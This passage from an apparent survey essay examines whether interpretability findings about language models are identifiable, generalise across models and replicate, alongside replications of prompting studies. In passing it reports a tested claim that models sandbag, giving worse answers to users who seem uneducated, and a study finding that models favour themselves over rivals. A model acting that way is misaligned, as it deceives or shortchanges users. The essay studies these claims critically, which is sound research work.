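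Known-answer networks are a more direct reply because they can show that a method is wrong about a mechanism. Researchers can't be sure which algorithm an ordinarily trained network learned, so they force a network to learn a particular one, but the result may be unlike any network that people want to understand. Exact patching's score of 0.28 may therefore reflect a real defect in the method or a peculiarity of the network, which Mueller and colleagues trained to have one particular circuit. Testing exact patching on many such networks, built in different ways, would help to tell which. Until then, a high place on the leaderboard is a reason to try a method, but researchers who use it on an ordinary model still need controls of their own.

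## Can the evidence single out one mechanism?

Several explanations can fit a trained network equally well, which leaves the mechanism unidentifiable even if a method beats every random control. Replication would not solve this problem even if every laboratory got the same circuit, because they might all be using a program that breaks ties between explanations in the same way.

### Two parts that do the same job

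*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a two-part system. Its input, X, is either 0 or 1. Parts A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. The output therefore always equals X.

Removing either A or B, by setting it to 0, doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input. Removing both leaves the output stuck at 0. Suppose a researcher tests a circuit by removing everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same. The circuits {A} and {B} both pass. Both are perfectly faithful, and both are minimal, because each has only one part and fails without it. Yet "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" are different claims, and the test gives no reason to prefer either. A preference for simpler circuits doesn't favour either one, because swapping A and B leaves the system unchanged.

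A different experiment can distinguish the circuits. If the researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the full system outputs 1. The circuit {B} doesn't contain A, so it predicts 0. The table shows how often each circuit would be wrong if X were 1 half the time.

| Circuit | No intervention | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| {A} | 0% | 0% | 50% |
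| {B} | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| {A, B} | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only {A, B} is right every time, and a search for the smallest faithful circuit would have rejected it for containing an unnecessary part.

Real models have this kind of redundancy too. For instance, backup heads can take over after an ablation, which researchers call the "hydra effect". Philosophers use the term "overdetermination" for cases where several causes are each enough to produce the same result. A real model is harder to study than the two-part system because an experimenter doesn't know beforehand which parts duplicate each other. A duplicate may matter only for some inputs, so it is hard to know which interventions would expose it.

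### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted how many explanations pass the usual tests. The researchers trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit.

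They followed two strategies that researchers use on larger models. The first begins with the circuit. They ran every possible circuit on its own and kept the 85 that always computed XOR correctly. For each circuit, they looked for a logical step, such as "both inputs are 1", that each neuron's activation could consistently represent. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

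The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The researchers looked for neurons that might hold the results of these steps and tested them with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching that checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. They tried only two algorithms on this network, but found 159 ways of matching them to neurons that scored 100%, including some for each algorithm.

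Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to about 910,000 for the strategy that begins with circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 for the other. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match to an algorithm. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four. Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logical function correctly.

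These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. The researchers list some of the explanations for another XOR network, and two of the successful algorithms look like descriptions of the same mechanism. They use the same neurons, but in one algorithm a neuron indicates that at least one input is 1, and in the other it indicates that neither is.

Other differences come from sorting each neuron's activations into only two categories. In one circuit from the same network, a neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when only one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. The neuron indicates "not both" if the dividing line is below the middle values, and "neither" if it is above them. Half of the circuit's 24 interpretations use each line. Allowing three levels would remove the need to choose between them.

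Even so, 85 different circuits passed before anyone had interpreted a neuron, so relabelling cannot explain all the variety. The problem also extends beyond networks with two inputs. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, searched its last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, each of the 3,209 can complete it, so the whole network has at least that many.

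None of these networks resembles a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be absent from larger systems. They say that anyone who believes it is absent needs to explain why. The number of alternative mechanisms grew as the networks went from two neurons to five, which is not encouraging, but the results for networks with several tasks suggest that a network that does more might allow fewer alternatives.

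### Finding an algorithm in a random network

Interchange interventions are central to *causal abstraction*, the idea that an algorithm explains a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. The test that swapped a carried digit inside Llama was an example. In large models, one neuron rarely holds one variable, so researchers first transform the activations. If h is the vector of activations, they calculate

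z = φ(h)

where φ is a reversible function, or alignment map. They replace some of the numbers in z with their values from another input, convert the result back with φ⁻¹, and let the network continue. Researchers usually train φ to make the swaps work and require it to be linear, which in practice means that it only rotates or reflects the vector.

The definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof has five assumptions:

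- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation exists that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why a match is always possible. Because each input has its own pattern of activations, the map can act as a lookup table that assigns each pattern whatever intermediate value the algorithm needs. After the swap, the map can convert the new values into an activation that produces the required output. In that case, the map carries out the algorithm that the researcher attributes to the network.

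Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments, because a proof that such a map exists does not show that training can find it. They trained a small network to report whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. Linear maps located the intermediate comparisons well in the early layers but much less well in the third. Non-linear maps were nearly perfectly accurate in every layer, so the apparent difference between the layers disappeared. The most complex map still achieved more than 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

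Sutter and colleagues then studied indirect-object identification in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm first determines the order of the two names, then uses that order to choose the answer. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to every model at random initialisation, although an untrained model cannot do the task. The maps also matched it, less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. The researchers measured accuracy on examples they had not used to train the maps, so the maps had not simply memorised individual sentences.

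Linear maps were more informative. In the largest model, their accuracy rose during training along with the model's own performance and approached 100% only at the end. A researcher using only linear maps would therefore have found the algorithm in the trained model but not in the random one. However, this approach assumes that the model stores its variables linearly, and there is evidence that some concepts are not stored this way. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because linear maps may miss a real mechanism, flexible ones can find a mechanism that isn't there, and nobody has a principled rule for how much flexibility to allow. Researchers never fully settled the same argument about how complex a probe should be.

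Despite the theorem, training does not always find a false match in practice. They tested an algorithm that copies the first vector to an intermediate step and works out the answer from there. Its accuracy stayed at about 50% even with a non-linear map, probably because the map was too small. A researcher who uses a flexible map still needs a random network as a control.

### What identifiability means formally

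The two-part system and the random Pythia models fail for different reasons. In the first, the experiments were too few to separate the candidates, and in the second, the class of possible explanations was too large. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a definition that covers both. An interpretability task consists of three choices:

- a set of questions about the network, with a weight for each, written μ
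- a class of permitted explanations, written E, such as circuits or linear probes
- a measure of error, D, for the difference between the network's answer and the explanation's answer

A question may concern ordinary behaviour ("What does the network output on this prompt?") or an intervention ("What would it output if this activation were 1?"). For a question q, let N(q) be the network's answer and e(q) the answer predicted by explanation e. The expected error is

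L(e) = average of D(N(q), e(q)) over questions q drawn from μ

The best explanation is the member of E with the lowest L. The task is identifiable if exactly one member has that value, apart from differences the researcher decided beforehand to ignore, such as a rotation of the axes. If several members tie, the researcher should report all of them. For the two-part system without interventions, this means reporting that either part is enough.

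Many familiar scores are versions of L. For probe accuracy, the questions are observed activations and the explanations are simple classifiers. Interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L when the questions are swaps and D is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. With any of these scores, a low L for one explanation does not show whether another has an equally low L.

#### More questions or fewer explanations

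The main remedy for redundancy is to add questions. If at least one permitted explanation answers every question correctly, a new question can only remove explanations from the set of perfect ones. Forcing A to 1 removed {B}, and forcing B to 1 removed {A}. But each new intervention takes computing time, and researchers have to think of the ones that would rule explanations out.

Underspecification occurs when a flexible method can fit the same data in many ways. The main remedy is to restrict the class of explanations, for example by limiting φ to linear maps or penalising a probe for complexity. This is not a substitute for adding questions. Suppose a researcher studying the two-part system permits only circuits with one part. This excludes the correct circuit, and {A} and {B} still tie if the questions treat the two parts alike. Adding questions would reveal the mistake, because neither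 circuit could answer them all.

Researchers can also choose the questions, the class or the error measure so that their preferred explanation fits best. The framework does not prevent this, but it calls for them to state their choices. Readers can then see that limiting a study to two algorithms was an assumption, not a finding that no others fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not call for this formality in exploratory work, where the purpose is to generate hypotheses, not test them.

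### Strong signals and important ones

Researchers can only compare explanations they have thought of, and they often start with whatever is most prominent in the activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can mislead, using a small network that learned to answer two unrelated yes-or-no questions about the same input. The answer to the easy question was a linear function of the input, while the hard question required a complicated non-linear calculation. The network answered both perfectly on new examples.

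The network only had to read each answer off the layer just before the output, so both answers had the same role there. But the easy answer explained more than 50% of the variation in that layer's activations, and the hard one only about 5%. The first principal components separated the inputs clearly by the easy answer but barely by the hard one. Even the neurons that carried information about the hard answer varied mostly with the easy one. A researcher who ranked signals by strength could therefore miss one of the two answers the network computes.

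Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. Representational similarity analysis, a common method, tests whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. By this measure, a network that had learned both tasks looked very much like one that had learned only the easy task, and quite unlike one that had learned only the hard task. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less like one another than like networks trained on easy ones.

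Lampinen and colleagues give two reasons for the imbalance. One is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and whatever they learn first takes up more of the variation. Training the network on the hard task first narrowed the gap. The other reason is that a network can represent a non-linear feature in more ways. For example, it can compute XOR by dividing up the inputs in several ways, and using more than one of them spreads the signal over many weak dimensions. Lampinen and colleagues used small networks and artificial data in their main experiments, but they report similar biases in transformers and image networks.

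The most extreme case they discuss is homomorphic encryption, which performs calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result is present but designed to be unreadable without the key. A computation can therefore be orderly even if no simple probe can read any of its steps. Encrypted calculation is too slow for many uses, and similar practical limits may push neural networks towards simpler formats. The example shows what is possible, but it isn't evidence that language models encode their intermediate results this way.

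Interventions only partly solve the problem. If researchers use principal components or a regression to choose what to alter, the experiment can confirm that a strong signal matters but cannot reveal the weak one they never altered. A forceful intervention may also override other mechanisms and make the altered feature look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and then checking which behaviours the known features fail to explain. In their example, a researcher who tested both questions would soon notice that the easy feature did not explain half of the answers. People who study internals therefore have a good reason to take behavioural work seriously.

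### What observation and intervention support

The strength of a claim should depend on the kind of evidence behind it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the "causal ladder" devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The ladder's three rungs are observation, intervention, and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case). Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. The paper's main example is a chat model's refusal of harmful requests.

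| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: activations at a layer predict refusal | Refusal is readable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: altering the activations changes how often the model refuses | Altering this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* mechanism of refusal, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
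| Counterfactual: a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt | The change would have worked for that prompt | The same change would work for other prompts |

Observation can't support the stronger claim in the first row because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both these activations and the refusal. An intervention can rule this out, but it doesn't show that the altered layer is the only one that matters, for the same reason that removing parts could not distinguish A from B.

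Joshi and colleagues find that researchers often describe their results in language that belongs higher up the ladder than their evidence. Training an SAE shows that a certain set of features reconstructs the activations well, which is an observation, but researchers may treat those features as the model's own concepts. Circuit discovery shows that ablating some parts changes the output on the tested prompts, but researchers may call those parts the key to the behaviour. The circuit that Yao and colleagues found for verb agreement supports only the narrower claim that its parts affect the output on the tested prompts, because another circuit might have passed the same tests.

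Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims about language models unverifiable without carefully controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for claims about a single activation. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see the result, whereas a doctor can't find out what would have happened to the same patient without the drug. It is harder to work out what the activation represents. If changing it makes the model refuse, the researcher still has to show that the activation represents harmfulness and not something that usually accompanies it, such as an aggressive tone.

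Whether researchers can separate two such meanings depends on what they can vary. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Joshi and colleagues describe a type of SAE trained on pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. With suitable pairs, it is mathematically guaranteed to recover those concepts. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the SAE cannot separate them, even with more pairs of the same sort.

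### Does an explanation have to be unique?

A realist would object that a network has fixed weights and performs a definite calculation, so there must be a fact about how it works even if present tests can't find it. The two-part system supports this view, because it has two pathways and the right interventions reveal both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, without rejecting realism, that realists especially need identifiability, because finding the true algorithm requires evidence that favours it over the others. Realism is less convincing for the XOR neuron with three levels of activation. The levels are a fact about the network, but whether the neuron "really" means "not both" or "neither" may depend only on how someone chooses to describe it.

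Méloux and colleagues make a similar comparison with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. If two explanations of a network agree about every possible intervention, it is hard to see what further experiment could favour one, but new interventions might still distinguish explanations that agree only about those tried so far, as {A} and {B} did.

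Other researchers would choose the simplest explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed criteria of this kind for mechanistic work, and scientists in other fields also use simplicity to choose between theories. Simplicity helps with alignment maps, where restricting the maps to linear functions separated trained models from random ones. It works less well for circuits. Among the XOR networks, sparsity did not single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues question whether anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. In the two-part system, preferring small circuits puts two wrong answers ahead of the right one. Researchers also need to check whether simplicity is a fair assumption, because a network may not have a simple mechanism if training has left it with spare pathways.

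The pragmatic reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues recall a dispute over one kind of patching. Critics said it could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a model works. Its defenders answered, among other things, that its explanations still predicted the model's behaviour and allowed people to change it. By that standard, several incompatible explanations could all be good enough.

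Whether they are depends on the purpose. Suppose the two-part system's output is harmful. Someone who only wants to predict it can use {A} or {B} and will always be right. An engineer who wants to prevent it and trusts {A} will disable that part and find that the harmful output continues. In a system this small, the failure would be obvious immediately. In a language model, the second pathway might matter only for requests the engineer did not test, so the repair would appear to have worked.

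## Do findings carry over to other inputs and other models?

A repair that works on every request an engineer tries may still fail to generalise to new requests or to the next version of the model, even if every figure in the original study can be reproduced exactly. Behavioural findings can also fail on newer models, but internal studies have the added difficulty of defining what it would mean for a finding to hold in a second network.

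### Parts without shared names

Anyone can give Linzen and colleagues' verb test to any model that predicts words, because every such model assigns probabilities to "is" and "are". A claim about an internal part is harder to transfer to another model. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the second head of layer 4 to do the same job in two models, even if they have the same design and training data. Olah and his collaborators could all call unit 4c:447 a car detector only because they were studying the same copy of InceptionV1.

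Researchers who move to another network therefore have to search for the part again, and they need a criterion to decide whether they have found it. Trott proposes five criteria, inspired by how neuroscientists match cell types.

| Criterion | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Functional | The parts do the same job, wherever they are |
| Positional | They are in the same layer, or the same fraction of the way through the network |
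| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training |
| Relational | They interact with other parts in the same way |
| Configurational | They occupy the same region of the space of weights or activations |

Trott considers only the functional criterion strictly necessary. Agreement on the others makes it more plausible that two mechanisms are the same, and disagreement can be informative if it goes with another difference between the models, such as size.

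### Heads that look one token back

Trott's test case is the "1-back head", an attention head that looks at the token just before the current one. For a sentence of n tokens, each head's score is

R = (A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)) / (n − 1)

where A(i,j) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token i to token j. A score of 1 would mean that it always looks one token back. Trott measured this in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine random seeds of each, 16 points in training and sentences from ten English stories.

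In models of every size, 1-back heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. They emerged slightly earlier and more sharply in the larger models, whose strongest heads also had higher scores. The curves for two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those for different sizes 0.95. The shared starting point is better evidence that the timing matched than these correlations are, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly.

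The heads' location was less consistent. Even in the smallest model, the heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and there was little agreement between models of different sizes. The results about location, unlike those about timing, also depended on how Trott scored the heads. Similarly, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that different seeds of Pythia-14M learned to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words along very similar trajectories, but that the layer containing the key heads varied.

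Trott measured what the heads attend to but not what they contribute to the model's predictions, which tests even the functional criterion only partly. The case was also meant to be easy, with a simple kind of head and closely related models. Success here is a minimum requirement and doesn't show that a circuit as complicated as the one for verb agreement would recur.

### What recurs after retraining

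The best candidate for a mechanism that recurs across models is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Harriet Vane" and "Harriet" appears again, an induction head looks back to the token that followed the first "Harriet" and makes "Vane" more likely. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each position, which token came before. Trott, drawing on work by Catherine Olsson and others, argues that induction heads meet four of the five criteria. They appear in models of various sizes, develop at similar times, tend to have similar relative positions and work with the same kind of partner. The partner is part of their definition, so that similarity adds little to the case. Researchers disagree about how far induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

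Other heads recur less reliably. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues trained models of 26 designs from scratch, with 50 runs for each smaller design and five for each version of GPT-2 Small. They compared each head's attention patterns with those of its closest match in the same layer of every other run, then averaged the similarities. In one eight-layer model, the average was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were usually the least stable, and longer prompts lowered the similarity.

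Some of the apparent stability outside the middle layers may arise because the heads there resemble one another. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within a single model, and found that those in the early and late layers were much alike while those in the middle were more distinctive. A head with many near-duplicates is easy to match in another run, even if that particular head has not recurred.

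The instability comes partly from how the models are trained. Training deeper models with AdamW, which steadily shrinks the weights, made their heads more consistent across runs, and the models predicted text about as well as before. The vectors that the layers revise were also more alike across runs than the heads were, but Bali and colleagues measured the vectors' similarity differently, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

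Individual neurons are the least likely to recur across models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used 100 million tokens of text to compare every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. Only 1–5% of the neurons were "universal", meaning that they had counterparts in the other models that consistently activated on the same inputs. Most of these had a clear interpretation, and some had a recognisable function, such as switching off an attention head. A later study of five GPT-2 models, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages of training, and that ablating universal neurons made the models' predictions significantly worse.

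Given these results, anyone explaining language models neuron by neuron might have to redo at least 95% of the explanations for each new model. The five models may still compute the same things, because two networks can spread the same information over different groups of neurons, which a comparison of single neurons would miss. SAEs are supposed to find better units than neurons, but their features vary with the random seed even when the model stays fixed.

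Large-scale structure seems to recur more often. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports very similar overall organisation in four seeds of a small model, though the researchers examined only one closely. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process computer code, argues that universality is several questions with different answers. For instance, the ranking of how much different languages share was consistent across models, but the amount was not. On present evidence, a claim about what a mechanism does or when it develops is more likely to hold after retraining than a claim about which part carries it out.

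### Steering vectors on new inputs

A mechanism or direction found with one set of prompts may also fail on others in the same model. The best-studied example is the steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to make some behaviour more likely. To construct one, they take questions that each have one answer that shows the behaviour and one that does not. They record the activations for both answers and take the average difference as the vector v. They then add λv, where λ sets the strength.

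Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions with a Llama and a Qwen chat model. They defined steerability as the slope of the model's preference for the target answer as the vector's multiplier, λ, went from −1.5 to 1.5. In several sets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, meaning the vector had the opposite of the intended effect. Published averages had hidden these reversals. One cause was the question format, as some vectors worked better when the target answer was option A and others when it was option B, even though the researchers had balanced the options in the training data.

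The vectors carried over fairly well to prompts with extra instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Across the question sets, steerability with and without the instructions had a correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The vectors tended to carry over less well when the instructions changed the model's normal behaviour a lot, though this relationship was weak. Even a weak relationship matters here, because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

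Question sets that were easy to steer in Llama also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen, with a correlation of 0.77, even though a steering vector made for one model cannot simply be added to the other.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found reversals for about a third of all questions in Llama 2, with rates in individual sets ranging from 3% to 50%. They also made vectors from the same questions with seven kinds of prompt. These had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they worked about equally well on average. Some of the vectors were therefore almost unrelated by Trott's configurational criterion but close to interchangeable by the functional one.

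Steering worked best when the activations for the two kinds of answer were clearly separated. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, confirmed this on six newer models and 38 datasets. Their most successful measure was

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

where μ is the steering vector and the two terms below the line are the total variation within each group of activations. They calculated this ratio from half of each dataset and tested the vector on the other half. The correlation between the ratio and steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. It doesn't show that separation causes success, and the questions were again multiple-choice. But researchers can use the ratio to predict which vectors are likely to fail, and that prediction held in three families of models.

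The right steering strength also differs between models. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that one method needed strengths more than 20 times smaller on a Llama model than on a Qwen and a Gemma model. Someone who reused a published strength on a different model could wrongly conclude that the finding doesn't generalise.

Prompting may be more dependable than methods that change a model's activations. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that prompting worked about equally well for broad and detailed requests about personality, sentiment and language. Activation methods could match or beat prompting on the broadest requests but did much worse on detailed ones.

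### Methods that worked on the first models

Some methods make an assumption about internals that is true only of the models their inventors studied. DoLa, a method for making answers more factual, compares word probabilities at an early layer and the final layer, and favours words whose probability has risen. It assumes that factual knowledge emerges gradually through the layers. Its inventors reported results only for the first generation of Llama models.

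In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested the method on ten models, using the best settings they found for each. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, accuracy rose from 26% to 32% in the original Llama and from 23% to 26% in Pythia. Accuracy did not change in five models and fell in three. In the models they examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers jumped at the same layer, so comparing that layer with earlier ones could not separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

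Da Silva and colleagues also found an error in the original scoring. On another measure, it made the first Llama's score appear to rise from 0.41 to 0.64, when it had risen only to 0.52. Rerunning the original code would have reproduced the inflated figure. They also tried two other steering methods on up to 36 models. Those results varied greatly too, and often showed no improvement.

Probes can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Smith and colleagues' SAE probe did so on new jailbreaks, but their ordinary linear probe performed well on the same jailbreaks, so the problem does not affect every internal method. Joshi and colleagues cite a similar failure of SAE probes in the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, and attribute it to training data that did not determine which features should generalise. These failures are a reason to test probes on data that differs from their training data.

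### When one model is enough

Trott discusses the argument that internal research needn't generalise, because describing a single model can be worthwhile in itself. One network is enough to prove that a mechanism is possible. For example, Hao and Linzen's results on their first BERT were enough, without the 25 further BERTs, to refute the claim that a network trained on text can never use a linear encoding of grammatical number.

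Such a proof still requires sound evidence about the one model, including controls for false positives and for other explanations, and it has to be worded as a claim about that model. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. Papers commonly described a finding from a single set of inputs in general terms. The team based these judgements largely on the verbs researchers used, some of which may only be the field's habitual wording.

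A study of one model is also enough if people care about that model itself, such as a chatbot with millions of users. An engineer repairing it doesn't need evidence from other networks, but does need evidence from many kinds of input, because users will write things that nobody tested. The findings may also no longer hold after the company updates the model. Trott quotes a 2020 essay by Olah and others, who wrote that if mechanisms mostly did not recur across models, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

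Automation might reduce this problem, since a program could search every new model for its circuits. Trott replies that researchers would still need criteria for comparing the results. The search would also have to be reliable, but current programs can return different circuits for the same model when someone resamples the prompts.

One model is not enough to support a claim about language models in general. Such claims are hard to test because few developers release versions of a model trained from different random seeds, though Pythia is an exception. Researchers who want to learn about the world from a network also need more than one model. Bali and colleagues give the example of a circuit found in a model trained on data about a disease. They would not accept the circuit as an account of the disease unless it recurred in retrained models. Even then the account might be wrong, because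 every training run could have learned the same bias from the same medical records.

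## How reproducible are behavioural studies of language models?

A behavioural study can also depend on one model, one set of prompts or one way of scoring the answers. If behavioural results are no easier to confirm than results about internals, poor reproducibility is a reason to be careful with both kinds of research rather than to prefer one. Several groups have rerun behavioural studies or repeated them with new questions, and many of the results changed.

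### Five claims about prompts

In 2024, Vaugrante and colleagues tested five published claims about how the wording of a prompt affects a model's reasoning:

- *Step-by-step prompting:* accuracy rises if the prompt ends with "Let's think step by step".
- *Expert prompting:* answers improve if the prompt tells the model to act as an expert on the subject.
- *Emotion prompting:* answers improve if the prompt adds a remark such as "This is very important to my career".
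- *Re-reading:* accuracy rises if the prompt repeats the question.
- *Sandbagging:* models give worse answers to users who seem too uneducated to check them.

Vaugrante and colleagues picked 150 questions from each of five collections, which ranged from school science to trick questions. They checked all 750 by hand, because many items in such collections are ungrammatical, ambiguous or wrong. Six models answered them between 6 and 17 June: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. The table compares the results with the researchers' description of the original claims.

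| Claim | Original result | Result in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 35.93% average gain | No average gain |
| Expert prompting | Better answers 48.5% of the time | 1% gain, not significant |
| Emotion prompting | 115% relative gain | 1% gain, not significant |
| Re-reading | Gains of 2.5–2.9% | Significant gain in the two Llama 3 models only |
| Sandbagging | Worse answers for less educated users | No significant difference |

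The evidence for the claim about emotion was weak even before anyone repeated the experiment. The original researchers tried eleven phrases and emphasised the gains from the best one. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the published figures over all eleven, the relative gain was only 2.58%.

In two of their new tests, Vaugrante and colleagues measured something different from the original studies. They counted correct answers to reasoning questions, whereas the expert-prompting study had asked a language model to compare the overall quality of answers and the sandbagging study had used questions about common falsehoods. An expert role might make an answer more thorough without making it more likely to be right.

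The re-reading test was too small to be conclusive. If a model gets about 85% of 750 questions right, chance alone can easily shift the difference in accuracy between two prompts by 3.6 percentage points in either direction, so a test on a single model would usually miss a real gain of 2.7 points.

### Changed models or easy questions?

A small sample can't explain the step-by-step result, because the original effect was so large. The models may have changed. The original study used GPT-3 and others of its generation, and Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that companies have since trained their models to reason in steps without being asked. Asking GPT-4o to reason in steps lengthened its average answer from 531 to 931 characters but changed its accuracy by only 0.01%. However, GPT-3.5 often did not reason in steps unless asked, and its gain in accuracy when asked was not significant either.

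The other possibility is that the questions had become too easy. A model that gets 85% right has only 15 points left to gain, and Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that scores on the trick questions were close to perfect. But this doesn't explain why step-by-step prompting lowered the larger Llama's accuracy by 11 points on one set of questions. That drop was statistically significant, though with 30 combinations of model and question set, we would expect one or two such results by chance.

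Researchers can't distinguish between the two explanations, because they would have to give the new questions to the original GPT-3 models, which are no longer available.

Newer tests support the explanation that the models have changed. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 2*, found that step-by-step prompting slightly improved the average accuracy of models without built-in reasoning but made their answers more variable. Models with built-in reasoning gained very little and took 20–80% longer. The effect also depends on the task. *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that step-by-step prompting can make models worse at tasks where deliberation makes people worse.

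*Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a second test of expert prompting, also found that telling a model it was an expert did not reliably improve its accuracy on difficult academic questions. Telling it that it was a layperson or a child often reduced its accuracy. Meincke, who worked on both reports, said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that such roles matter less now than people assumed when language models first appeared.

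So the original step-by-step finding may have been correct about the models of 2022 but wrong as a general claim about language models. Other behavioural findings have held up better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models favour themselves over rival models, and that this preference depends partly on which model they are told they are. The same researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the main experiment on four more families of open-weight models from the United States, China and Europe, using 1,920 queries in all.

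### Rerunning software-engineering studies

Vaugrante and colleagues used new questions and mostly new models, so they tested replicability. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing reproducibility by running the original researchers' code.

Angermeir and colleagues collected 85 papers with experiments on language models from two leading software-engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete, working code and data, but 13 of the 18 turned out to be unusable. They ran four of the remaining five studies 30 times each and the most expensive one 15 times. They counted an original figure as reproduced if it fell within the middle 95% of the new results.

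| What the study tested | Original figures within the new range |
|---|---|
| Translating programs into other languages | 0 of 2 |
| Summarising code | None |
| Writing regular expressions (text-search patterns) | 5 of 26 |
| Finding security flaws | About two thirds |
| Parsing computer logs | 25 of 32 |

None of the five studies reproduced fully. Angermeir and colleagues judged the last two partly reproducible and the other three not reproducible.

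Some of the failures were large. The first study had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs successfully, but the new results ranged from 45.6% to 55.3%. In the second, a method of adding information to the prompt now produced worse summaries of Python and PHP code than the simpler method it was meant to improve on.

The verdicts on the other studies need more care, because a noisy result can pass this test more easily than a stable one. In one setting of the security study, precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) varied from 50% to 82% between runs, so the original figure of 75.2% passed, but many other figures would have too. The log-parsing results varied much less, so some original figures failed by tiny margins. One was 0.857, just below the lowest rerun value of 0.862.

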